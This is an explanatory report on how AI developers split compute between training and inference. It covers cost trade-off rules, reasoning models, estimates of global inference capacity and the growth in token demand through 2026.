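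Because of that date, the figures for 2025 and 2026 were predictions. Deloitte repeated them without a method of its own, so they shouldn't count as evidence separate from Liang's article. Deloitte defines inference only broadly, as using models to answer questions and carry out tasks for consumers and businesses. It describes some of the work of improving models after initial training as a mix of training and inference, but doesn't say which of the two it counts that work under.

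Even so, the predictions were reasonable. The prediction that inference would use half of compute in 2025 matches OpenAI's split for that year, although it is slightly below the global range of 56–75%. The prediction of two-thirds for 2026 is within that range, but the range describes the end of 2025, and inference's share has probably risen since then.

Chip sales don't show how compute is divided, because the same chips can be used for both training and inference. Deloitte expects sales of chips designed for inference to exceed $50 billion in 2026, and sales of general-purpose AI chips to reach $200 billion or more. If buyers ran inference only on the specialised chips, inference would account for roughly a fifth of chip spending, far below the two-thirds of compute that Deloitte attributes to it. Most inference must therefore run on the same expensive chips that developers use for training.

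## What determines how much a developer spends on training and on inference?

A developer can often reach the same performance by spending more on training and less on each answer, or the reverse. If the two substitute for each other about equally well, the developer minimizes total cost by spending similar amounts on training and inference. This argument is more useful for ruling out extreme splits than for predicting an exact one, because growth, competition and reasoning models can each change the split substantially.

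### Ways to trade one for the other

The simplest way to reduce the compute needed for each answer is to train a smaller model on more text. Halving the number of parameters roughly halves the compute per answer, but the smaller model needs extra training to match the larger one. DeepMind found in its 2022 Chinchilla study that about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed training budget. Training well beyond that ratio is called overtraining.

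Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated when overtraining reduces total compute. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more text would match that quality with 17% less compute across training and inference. The training and inference figures in the table are calculated from that saving and the rule of thumb that inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

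| Operations | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 4.8 × 10^22 | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Inference | 5.2 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Total | 10.0 × 10^22 | 8.3 × 10^22 |
| Inference share | 52% | 34% |

Training a smaller model on more data saves more compute as inference demand grows. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model that will process 10 trillion tokens during inference, Sardana and colleagues recommend training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. Training then takes 29% more compute and inference takes 55% less, which reduces the total by 28%. They also trained 47 models, some on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that quality kept improving with more data. It improved more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary training runs predict, so the real savings are probably somewhat smaller than calculated.

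Distillation also moves compute from inference to training. The developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger, better one, then serves the small model to customers. In pruning, the developer removes the parameters that matter least and retrains the rest.

Other techniques work in the opposite direction. In repeated sampling, a model attempts a problem several times and a program or another model picks the best attempt. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is:

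1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would have an 88% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 20 attempts, using 20 times the compute. This helps only if something can recognise the correct answer. Longer reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, also uses more compute per answer but doesn't need a separate check.

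In a 2023 report for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much several techniques can trade training compute against inference compute at constant performance. The table gives the largest trade they found for each technique.

| Technique | Change in training | Change in inference |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 16 times more | 5 times less |
| Pruning | 5 times more | 10 times less |
| Search through possible moves in a game | 40 times less | 40 times more |
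| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000 times less | 1 million times more |

The figures predate reasoning models, and some come from distant fields: the pruning data are for image models, and the search data are for the board game Hex. Developers can combine techniques, but Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

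Overtraining and repeated sampling can work well together, though. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted formulas to 106 small models to find the best model size when the developer plans to use repeated sampling. They recommend much smaller models trained for much longer. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters could make about 27 attempts within the inference budget and succeeded 50% of the time. The best Chinchilla-style model had 455 million parameters, could make only about two attempts within that budget, and succeeded 27% of the time.

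Roberts and colleagues tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and their scoring assumed that someone could always spot a correct answer. They also fixed the training and inference budgets separately, so their result shows how to spend each budget but not how to divide money between them. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to divide a single budget between the two. In that model, training makes each extra attempt more useful, so the best plan puts more into training until that effect levels off.

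### Why the two budgets should be similar

Ege Erdil derived a simple rule for the split in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Let T be training compute and I total inference compute, and suppose that performance depends on both:

performance = T^a × I^b

Raising T by 1% raises performance by about a%, so the developer can cut I by about a/b% and end up where it started. The change costs 1% of T and saves a/b% of I. If the saving is larger than the cost, the developer should train more, and if it is smaller, it should train less. At the cheapest point the two are equal:

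T = (a/b) × I, or T/I = a/b

If the exponents are equal, a developer minimizes total compute by spending the same amount on training and inference. Suppose it spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times as much training compute lets it use a tenth of the inference compute, it can spend 10 units on each, reducing its total from 101 to 20.

Erdil also works through a case with unequal exponents, where ten times more training saves a hundred times as much inference. That means a = 2 and b = 1, so training should get two-thirds of the compute. A developer with 300 units might start by splitting them evenly:

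- 150 on training and 150 on inference: 300 in total
- 26% more training and 37% less inference: 189 + 95 = 284 in total, with the same performance

The second plan is already at the optimal two-to-one ratio. To use all 300 units, the developer should spend 200 on training and 100 on inference. The same adjustment from that split would raise the total to 315.

The best split in this example is two to one, but an even split costs only 6% more. When the exponents are equal, a 70:30 split costs 9% more than an even one, an 80:20 split 25% more, and a 90:10 split 67% more. A developer therefore has a strong reason to avoid 90:10 but little reason to care whether inference gets 40% or 60%.

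Applying the rule to the trades in Villalobos and Atkinson's table gives inference shares from 33%, for repeated sampling with checks that take little compute, to 63%, for overtraining. These shares use each technique's average rate of exchange over its whole range, but the rule depends on the rate at the developer's current position, which outsiders don't know.

Higher demand doesn't change the ratio of training to inference compute as long as the trade-off holds. Total inference compute is the number of answers multiplied by the compute per answer. If demand grows a hundredfold and the exponents are equal, the developer should use ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much per answer. Total inference compute then also grows tenfold.

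### Training once and running many copies

A developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, whereas every human worker has to be trained separately. Epoch AI uses this difference to argue that AI has increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the compute more than doubles the output. Twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work. If ten times more training also saves 10^c times as much inference, then:

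output ∝ I × T^c

When c = 1, doubling either training or inference compute doubles output, so doubling both quadruples output for twice the compute. The best ratio of training to inference compute, T/I, equals c whatever the total, so having more compute doesn't by itself favour either use.

Increasing returns must eventually end, because at some point further training no longer reduces the compute a model needs for a given task. Any further compute for that task should then go to inference. Before that point, increasing returns could greatly speed up growth. Epoch AI describes an imaginary economy in which AI makes chips and all the chips are used for AI. Each doubling of the chip stock also improves the models, so growth keeps accelerating. The example assumes that chips never wear out and that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers, so it is an illustration of the mechanism,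 not a forecast.

### Where the simple rule breaks down

Erdil thinks that if the rule fails, the most likely reason is that the trade-off has limits. Suppose demand grows a hundredfold, as before, but the developer runs out of techniques once it has cut the compute per answer to a fifth. With equal exponents, training grows fivefold and inference twentyfold, so inference's share rises from 50% to 80%. New techniques could extend the range, and developers can also shrink a new generation of larger models.

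The rule is also unclear about what counts as training. Erdil used OpenAI's statement that it generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each training token takes about three times as much compute as an inference token, so training and a year of inference took similar amounts of compute. That comparison covers only a final training run, which is a small part of R&D compute spending at the three developers that Denain and Wu studied.

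OpenAI's figures for 2024 fit a loose version of the rule under either definition, since the amounts differ by less than a factor of ten. It spent 3.6 times as much on inference as on final training runs, and 36% as much on inference as on all R&D. The broader definition is more useful for a forecast because experiments also make models better and cheaper to run. But R&D compute doesn't behave exactly like T in the formula, because the results of experiments can benefit several generations of models and rivals can copy them.

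#### Training for next year's customers

Erdil's calculation compares the cost of training a model with the cost of all the inference it will ever do, but developers' accounts show spending on both in a single year. When a company is growing fast, it spends this year's training budget on a model that will serve next year's larger demand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a hypothetical example in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, but the company also spends $10 billion training its successor. Spending on training and inference is equal over the first model's life, but inference is only 9% of the company's compute spending in the second year.

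If the two budgets are equal over each model's life and spending grows at a steady rate, then:

inference share in a given year = 1 ÷ (1 + growth factor^gap)

The gap is the average time in years between training a model and serving it.

| Annual growth in compute spending | Inference share, half-year gap | Inference share, one-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 33% | 20% |
| 3 times | 37% | 25% |
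| 2 times | 41% | 33% |
| 1.5 times | 45% | 40% |
| No growth | 50% | 50% |

Epoch AI finds that compute spending has grown about four times a year at Anthropic and three times at OpenAI. At those rates, the table gives inference 20–33% of spending at Anthropic and 25–37% at OpenAI. Both developers spent a larger share on inference in 2025. OpenAI's split was about even, and one set of press reports cited by Epoch AI implies about 40% for Anthropic, with $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for R&D. The trade-off may favour inference, or demand may have been higher than the developers planned for. The table's exact shares are less reliable than the finding that slower growth raises inference's share. Limits on chips, money and power are likely to slow growth before 2030, which should raise that share even if nothing else changes.

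Falling chip prices also favour inference, though the effect is smaller. The rule applies to money, and a dollar spent later on inference buys more compute than a dollar spent now on training. If a dollar buys 30% more compute a year later, equal spending on training and inference over a model's life gives inference about 57% of the compute.

#### Demand and competition

Developers have to order chips long before they know how much customers will use them. Amodei says a company first chooses its total compute and has a target for the split between training and inference, but demand then determines the actual split. His example is a company that pays $100 billion a year for compute and earns $3 for every dollar it spends on inference. The middle row below shows his example, and the other two rows change only the level of demand.

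| Inference | R&D | Revenue | Profit after compute costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $70 billion | $90 billion | −$10 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| $70 billion | $30 billion | $210 billion | $110 billion |

A developer has less compute left for research when demand is higher than expected, and more when it is lower. One year's split between research and inference may therefore reflect a forecasting error more than the split the developer considers best.

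Amodei expects the long-run R&D share to be neither 5% nor 95%, for much the same reason as Erdil. Each extra dollar spent on training improves a model less than the previous dollar did. Raising R&D from 50% to 70% of a $100 billion budget gives only 1.4 times as much compute for research, and the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or paying engineers. Dwarkesh Patel objected that a company expecting very fast progress should spend more than half on R&D and accept losses. The strength of that objection depends on how much a slightly better model is worth.

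Competition can make a slightly better model worth a lot, because customers can switch to the developer that offers it. Erdil's rule leaves this out, since it only gives the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance. Part of what a developer gains from extra training is business taken from other developers, who then have to train more in response. Amodei expects this to push research budgets up, though he thinks an industry with only a few large companies can stay profitable.

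High profits on inference also let developers fund more research themselves. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says compute costs $10–15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. At that peak, inference would cost 20–30 cents per dollar of revenue. A developer that spent all its revenue on compute and raised no outside money would then use only 20–30% of its compute for inference. According to the podcast's summary, developers are already moving compute from inference to R&D as AI becomes more useful for research.

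### A model of profit-maximising training

Erdil minimises cost for a given performance, so his rule can't show how good a model the developer should build. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, let the developer choose the model's size, its training data and the number of tokens it sells. A better model attracts more customers, and selling more tokens lowers the price:

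price per token = value of the model's quality − δ × tokens sold

compute cost = (6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens sold) ÷ E

Here δ measures how quickly the price falls as sales rise, and E is the number of operations a dollar buys. Dividing the two parts of the cost gives the split:

training ÷ inference = 3 × training tokens ÷ tokens sold

The training and inference budgets are equal when the developer sells three tokens for every token it trains on. Erdil's OpenAI example uses the same accounting, and the ratio there was 3.6 to one.

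Hao and Merrill agree with Amodei that diminishing returns limit training, and they calculate how fast training spending can grow before it stops being profitable. They assume that hardware becomes 37% more cost-effective each year and that better methods cut the compute a given result needs by a factor of three. The limit then depends on how much customers value better models:

| What customers will pay | Fastest profitable growth in training spending |
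|---|---|
| Rises with the logarithm of quality | 4.1 times a year |
| Rises in proportion to quality | 7.6 times a year |

They compare these limits with Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year, and conclude that developers are training too much in the first case. But the limits apply to growth in dollars spent, while the estimate is for growth in operations. If a dollar buys 37% more operations each year, fivefold growth in compute requires spending to grow only about 3.65 times, which is within both limits. Spending may still be growing too fast, because the limits are upper bounds and the best rate could be well below them.

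Contrary to Erdil, Hao and Merrill's model predicts that training takes a growing share of compute as developers grow. In their formulas, ten times as much training data roughly doubles an AI model's quality, and token sales at most roughly double with it, so the ratio of training tokens to tokens sold keeps rising. But in 2025, OpenAI's spending on inference grew much faster than its spending on R&D. A likely reason for the mismatch is that Hao and Merrill hold demand fixed for any given quality and price, while real customers kept finding new uses for AI.

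If developers run out of training data, however, cheaper hardware reduces training spending, because the same run costs less and they have no more data for a larger one. Inference becomes cheaper too, so the split between training and inference changes little.

Two simplifications make the model a weak test of Erdil's rule. It assumes that model size and training data are useful only in a fixed proportion, which rules out overtraining, one of the main ways to spend more on training in order to spend less on inference. It also assumes a monopoly, so it leaves out the pressure to train more than rivals do. Its main contribution is showing that the best amount of training depends on how much customers will pay for quality, which nobody has measured well.

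### How reasoning models changed the trade-off

OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, was the first of a new kind of model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. These models gave developers two new ways to use compute, by doing more reinforcement learning during training and by having the model reason longer for each answer.

*How Well Does RL Scale?*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord in October 2025, compares the gains from reinforcement learning and from reasoning at inference, using OpenAI's charts for o1. On a mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in reasoning raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore added about half as many points as a tenfold increase in reasoning, so matching the gain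 from a hundredfold increase in reasoning would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

In Erdil's formula, that makes the exponent for reinforcement learning half the exponent for inference, so a developer should spend half as much on reinforcement learning as on inference. Developers of early reasoning models spent far less than that on reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that it added only about 1% to the cost of training those models, which explains why developers could increase it so quickly. A tenfold increase raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of the original model. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that by July 2025 the company was spending as much on reinforcement learning as on the rest of training.

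For ordinary training on text, the exchange rate is nearly the reverse. Ord cites estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. By Erdil's rule, training would then get 60% of the compute. The best split therefore depends on whether developers can still improve models through ordinary training. If they can't, the remaining ways to improve them favour giving a larger share to inference.

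### Does the cost of inference last?

Ord thinks reinforcement learning has few cheap gains left and that most further progress of this kind will require longer reasoning. In one example, a reasoning model needed about 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor to reach its best results. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it has to pay for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord therefore expects a lasting cost per use that more customers won't reduce.

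Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of a given capability falls quickly. To solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months, a rate equivalent to falling to a fifth in a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year. It attributes the decline to smaller models that imitate larger ones, shorter reasoning, more efficient software and cheaper chips.

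Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also change those slopes. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale than o1, a newer reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast as an older one. But Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks may somewhat overstate the fall in costs, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in ordinary use. Models may also need to be above a certain size to work well as agents.

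Ord mostly describes the cost of the newest capabilities and Epoch AI the cost of older ones, so both can be right. At the rates Epoch AI gives, a 30-fold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in about one and a half to two years. By then, developers may have released a better model that reasons for even longer. Inference costs will stay high if customers keep moving to the newest model, but fall for those satisfied with the capabilities they already have.

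Developers can also replace some of their recurring spending on inference with one-off spending on training. In an earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind had the model play 25,000 games against itself using a slow search through possible moves, then trained it to predict the search's choices without searching. The improved model made the next round of searches better, and DeepMind repeated the process many times.

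A language-model developer could have a model reason at great length about a set of problems once, keep the best answers, and train the next model to reach them in fewer steps. The compute used to generate those answers counts as R&D, so if developers rely heavily on this method, longer reasoning could raise R&D's share of compute instead of the share that goes to serving customers. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and less reliably for tasks such as writing essays, where the developer has to judge quality in some other way.

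## How fast are demand for inference and the capacity to serve it growing?

The world's capacity to serve AI models has recently grown three- to fivefold a year, depending on the kind of work. Token counts available in May 2026 suggested that demand was growing about tenfold a year, but a newer figure from Google is closer to fourfold. Cheaper tokens have not reduced the need for chips so far, because customers have used many more tokens and kept moving to more demanding models.

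### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and saves the results in memory, in the key-value cache. In the second, called decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to fetch the model's parameters and the cache from memory again.

Arithmetic speed usually limits how fast a model reads a prompt, because the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it on thousands of tokens. Memory speed usually limits how fast the model writes its response, and serving many requests together only partly eases that limit because each request needs its own cache.

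### How many tokens the world's chips could write

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world could produce if every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025 served Kimi K2.6. This model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. The chips, 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s in racks of 72, made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the time. In the basic case, each request has an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer.

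The calculation assumes that a chip can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

time for a stage = the larger of computing time and data-movement time

The table gives both times for one GB200 rack that handles B requests together.

| Stage | Computing time | Data-movement time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 1 ms × B | 0.9 ms + 0.0005 ms × B |
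| Writing the answers | 0.5 ms × B | 868 ms + 0.5 ms × B |
| Both | 1.5 ms × B | 869 ms + 0.5 ms × B |

The 868 ms is the time spent fetching the parameters, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits each. The rack can move 576 TB a second, so one fetch takes 0.87 ms. Reading the prompts takes one fetch, and writing the answers takes 1,000. With a single request, the rack would write only about 1,150 tokens per second.

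Providers can have the rack start reading the next group of prompts while it is still writing answers to the previous group. This uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, and the whole job then takes the longer of the two times in the bottom row. Those times are equal at 869 requests. Adding requests raises output up to that point, because memory speed is the limit. Beyond it, arithmetic limits the rack to writing 1,000 tokens every 1.5 ms, or about 670,000 per second.

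Another common technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to predict several tokens ahead. The large model then checks them all in one pass, which saves fetches. Epoch AI estimates that this makes writing about three times faster for a given number of requests. Because it doesn't speed up reading, the overall speedup is 1.6 to 2 times, and it disappears once arithmetic becomes the limit.

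Real racks fall short of these ideal speeds. Epoch AI adjusted its model to match 111 test runs from InferenceX, a public benchmark by SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6. The best fit was 65% of peak arithmetic speed, 30% of peak memory speed, and a delay of 5 ms per token. That lowers the output of a GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens per second:

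27,000 racks × 400,000 = 10.8 billion tokens per second

Another 21,000 GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion tokens per second. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed users will accept, so that is enough capacity to generate about 570 million answers at once.

The adjustment matters a great deal because the ideal model overestimated the output of the test runs fivefold on average. The error was smaller in the runs with the highest output, but even those used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the 400,000 figure is an extrapolation. Epoch AI also assumes that every chip sold is serving customers, which was probably true of only about half the world's compute. Leaving out the other 60% of AI compute lowers the estimate, although older chips are much less suited to this work.

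### Why long prompts cut capacity 40-fold

Capacity falls to about 6 billion tokens per second with 25,000-token prompts, a typical length for coding agents, and to 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. The main reason is attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. A prompt 16 times as long has 16 times as many tokens, each related to 16 times as many others, so attention takes 256 times as much arithmetic.

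The next table breaks down the 1 ms that a GB200 rack takes to read an 8,000-token prompt. Passing the tokens through the parameters takes about 0.7 ms, at two operations per parameter, and attention takes the remaining 0.3 ms.

| Arithmetic to read one prompt | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tokens through the parameters | 0.7 ms | 11 ms |
| Attention | 0.3 ms | 77 ms |
| Total | 1.0 ms | 88 ms |

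Writing also slows because the cache is about 15 times as large. With this slowdown included, these rounded figures imply a 60-fold fall in capacity, compared with 40-fold in Epoch AI's full calculation. Rounding probably explains most of the gap, since each 0.1 ms of attention in the short prompt becomes 26 ms in the long one.

Agents need less reading than Epoch AI's model suggests, because the model treats every request as if nothing were cached. Each step of an agent's work repeats most of the previous prompt, so a server that has cached that prompt only has to read the new part. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark based on coding sessions in which more than 95% of the prompt was already in the cache. The benchmark also reproduces the pauses in those sessions and the helper agents that the main agent starts, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*.

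If 95% of a 128,000-token prompt is cached, the chip processes only 6,400 new tokens. It still has to compute how they relate to the whole prompt, so the arithmetic falls by about 90% rather than 95%. Memory then becomes the tighter limit, and the 500 million figure is probably several times too low for well-run agents.

A test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius supports this, according to Nexithon Technologies. They kept 512 coding sessions open on a server with eight B300s, which use the same silicon as the GB300. Adding shared storage for the caches raised output 3.7-fold. Without it, 60% of the input the chips processed was text they had already processed. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an interest in the result, but the test ran for eight hours per configuration on realistic work.

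### Growth in capacity and the Inference Performance Index

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the total computing power of the world's AI chips was growing 3.4-fold a year and their total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. It estimated that the number of tokens these chips could generate grew about 3.4-fold a year for both short and long prompts, assuming the size of the AI model being served stayed the same.

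Epoch AI's chart extends that rate to 2032, which is too optimistic. The stock of compute grew by a factor of only 2.6 in the most recent year. It would need to grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year from the end of 2026 to reach the central estimate of 480 million H100e in 2030.

Peak arithmetic speed doesn't capture much of what newer chips gain from better memory and links. The Inference Performance Index, which Li published in November 2026, instead compares chips on a fixed set of work and reports the results in GB300 equivalents. A GB300 can do about 25 times as much agentic work as an H100. One million H100e of GB300s is about 395,000 chips, which could therefore do as much agentic work as 9.9 million H100s.

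Part of the difference comes from the links between chips. Nexithon Technologies, citing the index, reports that a GB300 in a rack of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight. A larger group can spread one copy of the model over more chips, which leaves more memory for the caches of individual requests.

The index also changes the growth rate. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) applies it to chip sales and finds that capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so the average H100e could do about 77% more agentic work than a year earlier. Epoch AI's May model missed most of this gain, probably because it didn't model the links between chips separately.

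If the average H100e kept improving by 77% a year, agentic capacity would grow about 3.1 times a year to 2030, even if the stock of compute grew only 1.8 times a year. Continued improvement at that rate is far from certain, because much of the recent gain came from replacing groups of eight chips with racks of 72. A similar gain in the next generation of chips would have to come from another source.

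Nvidia says that it has. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that a rack of its new Vera Rubin chips writes up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack on agentic work. Nvidia made the measurement itself, and "up to" matters because output depends heavily on how long users are willing to wait. Nexithon Technologies gives two results for Vera Rubin from MLCommons, an industry benchmark group:

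| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 160.9 |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 31.9 |

The larger total is 61 times the smaller one, but each user gets tokens at a fifth of the speed, which is just below the 35 tokens per second that Epoch AI considers acceptable. A comparison of two chips can therefore give very different results depending on the required speed.

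### How many tokens people use

Nobody publishes a complete count of the tokens people use, so forecasters rely on partial measures.

| Measure | Tokens per second | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| All Google products, reported May 2026 | 1.2 billion | about 10 times a year |
| All providers, estimated by the newsletter Exponential View | 5 billion | about 10 times a year |
| Google's API, October 2026 | 0.53 billion | 40% in three months |
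| All software engineers who use AI daily, if they used it heavily | 0.2–4 billion, answers only | not measured |

#### Google

Google's total very likely includes prompts as well as answers. If there are eight prompt tokens for every answer token, 1.2 billion tokens per second would include only about 130 million answer tokens. Many of these are in Google Search summaries, which a much smaller model than Kimi K2.6 could write. Google's token count may therefore grow much faster than the compute needed to serve it.

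The newest figure covers only Google's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Google's models. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that API traffic rose 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. At that pace, it would grow 3.8-fold in a year.

One company's API traffic in a single quarter is too little evidence to reject the tenfold estimate, but the data is newer and excludes search summaries. It might also understate demand, because token counts measure only what providers served, and a provider that is short of chips can't serve everything its customers want.

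Growth in the number of users explains little of the rise in tokens, and heavier use matters more. The Gemini app's user base grew 54% in a year, from about 650 million to 1 billion. Koparkar cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, showing that agentic work takes 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. If a fifth of users' chat requests became agentic tasks, total tokens would rise 3.8-fold with no new users.

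Quilici and colleagues say that long agentic sessions have come to dominate inference traffic since November 2025, and that businesses' spending on OpenAI's agents overtook their ChatGPT spending in April 2026. A token that the server takes from its cache needs much less compute than one it has to read afresh. As agents take over, more tokens come from the cache, so the number of tokens grows faster than the compute needed to process them.

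#### All providers

Exponential View's total of 5 billion tokens per second is a quarter of Epoch AI's capacity estimate for short prompts. The gap is larger if the total includes prompts, as Google's probably does, because the capacity estimate counts only answer tokens. The next table converts the total to answer tokens. Its last column shows how long demand would take to reach capacity if demand grew 10-fold a year and capacity grew 3.4-fold.

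| Prompt length | Answer tokens used per second | Capacity | Share in use | Time until full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 560 million | 20 billion | 3% | 3.3 years |
| 25,000 | 190 million | 6 billion | 3% | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 | 39 million | 500 million | 8% | 2.4 years |

Demand would fill the capacity sooner if models were larger. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per answer token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot does for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin is about 50% and that Moonshot sells close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 almost four times as expensive to run. If all demand were for models of that size, demand would use 10–29% of the capacity and fill it in one to two years.

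These times depend mostly on how fast demand grows. If demand grew 3.8 times a year, like Google's API traffic, it would take more than 20 years to fill the capacity in any of the table's three rows. At that rate, demand would never catch up if capacity grew 4.6 times a year. The two sources for the tenfold rate are also not fully independent, because Exponential View's total includes Google's tokens, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

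#### Software engineers

Epoch AI's third approach starts from the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If prompts were 25 times as long as answers, that is roughly 1 million answer tokens per employee each day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which buys about 5 million answer tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, along with the prompts for them.

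There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share holds worldwide, about 14 million engineers use AI every day. If each used between 1 million and 25 million answer tokens a day, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. With 128,000-token prompts, meeting the upper end of that demand would take eight times the capacity of all the Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's model.

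The upper end is too high to be a realistic estimate of current demand. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 a day for 250 working days, they would spend over $1 trillion a year, about ten times OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue in August 2026. Apple's figure is also a spending limit for some engineers, not an average. The calculation is more useful as an estimate of how far demand could grow within a single profession.

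Use inside AI developers is growing even faster. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last long, since it would mean an increase of about 4,000-fold in a year, but internal inference could become a much larger use of compute before the growth slows.

### Do cheaper tokens reduce the need for chips?

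The compute that inference needs depends on how much people use AI and how much compute each use takes:

growth in compute needed = growth in use × change in compute per use

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year. The rate differs widely between tasks, and an earlier Epoch AI analysis found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance it tracked.

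Better chips explain only a small part of this fall in price. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year, which leaves a factor of 8.7 for smaller models, better software and lower profit margins. If margins stayed the same, last year's work would need about 11% as much compute today, so total compute use would fall unless people used at least 8.7 times as much AI of the same quality. Better chips would explain more of the fall for agentic work, where they have improved more than their peak speed suggests.

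However, many customers pay extra for a model better than last year's best. Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025, according to Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 8 points higher than Kimi K2.6 and costs 7.5 times as much per token. The price of the best available model has fallen much more slowly than the price of a fixed level of performance, so the compute behind each answer has fallen more slowly too.

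Revenue is the clearest evidence that growth in use has more than made up for lower prices. Demand is elastic when a price cut raises use enough to increase total spending. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, by You and Bye's estimate. If tokens grew tenfold in a year while revenue grew fourfold, the average price per token fell by 60%. Some of that growth would have happened without cheaper tokens because the models also became more capable, so these figures overstate how strongly customers respond to price.

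Google's accounts also suggest that few of its chips are idle. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Google Cloud's revenue as $30.7 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and its operating income as $11.1 billion, up from $3.6 billion. Its operating margin therefore rose from about 24% to 36%. With many idle chips, Google would probably have had to cut prices and accept a lower margin. But Google Cloud also sells ordinary computing and storage, so these figures don't measure demand for AI alone.

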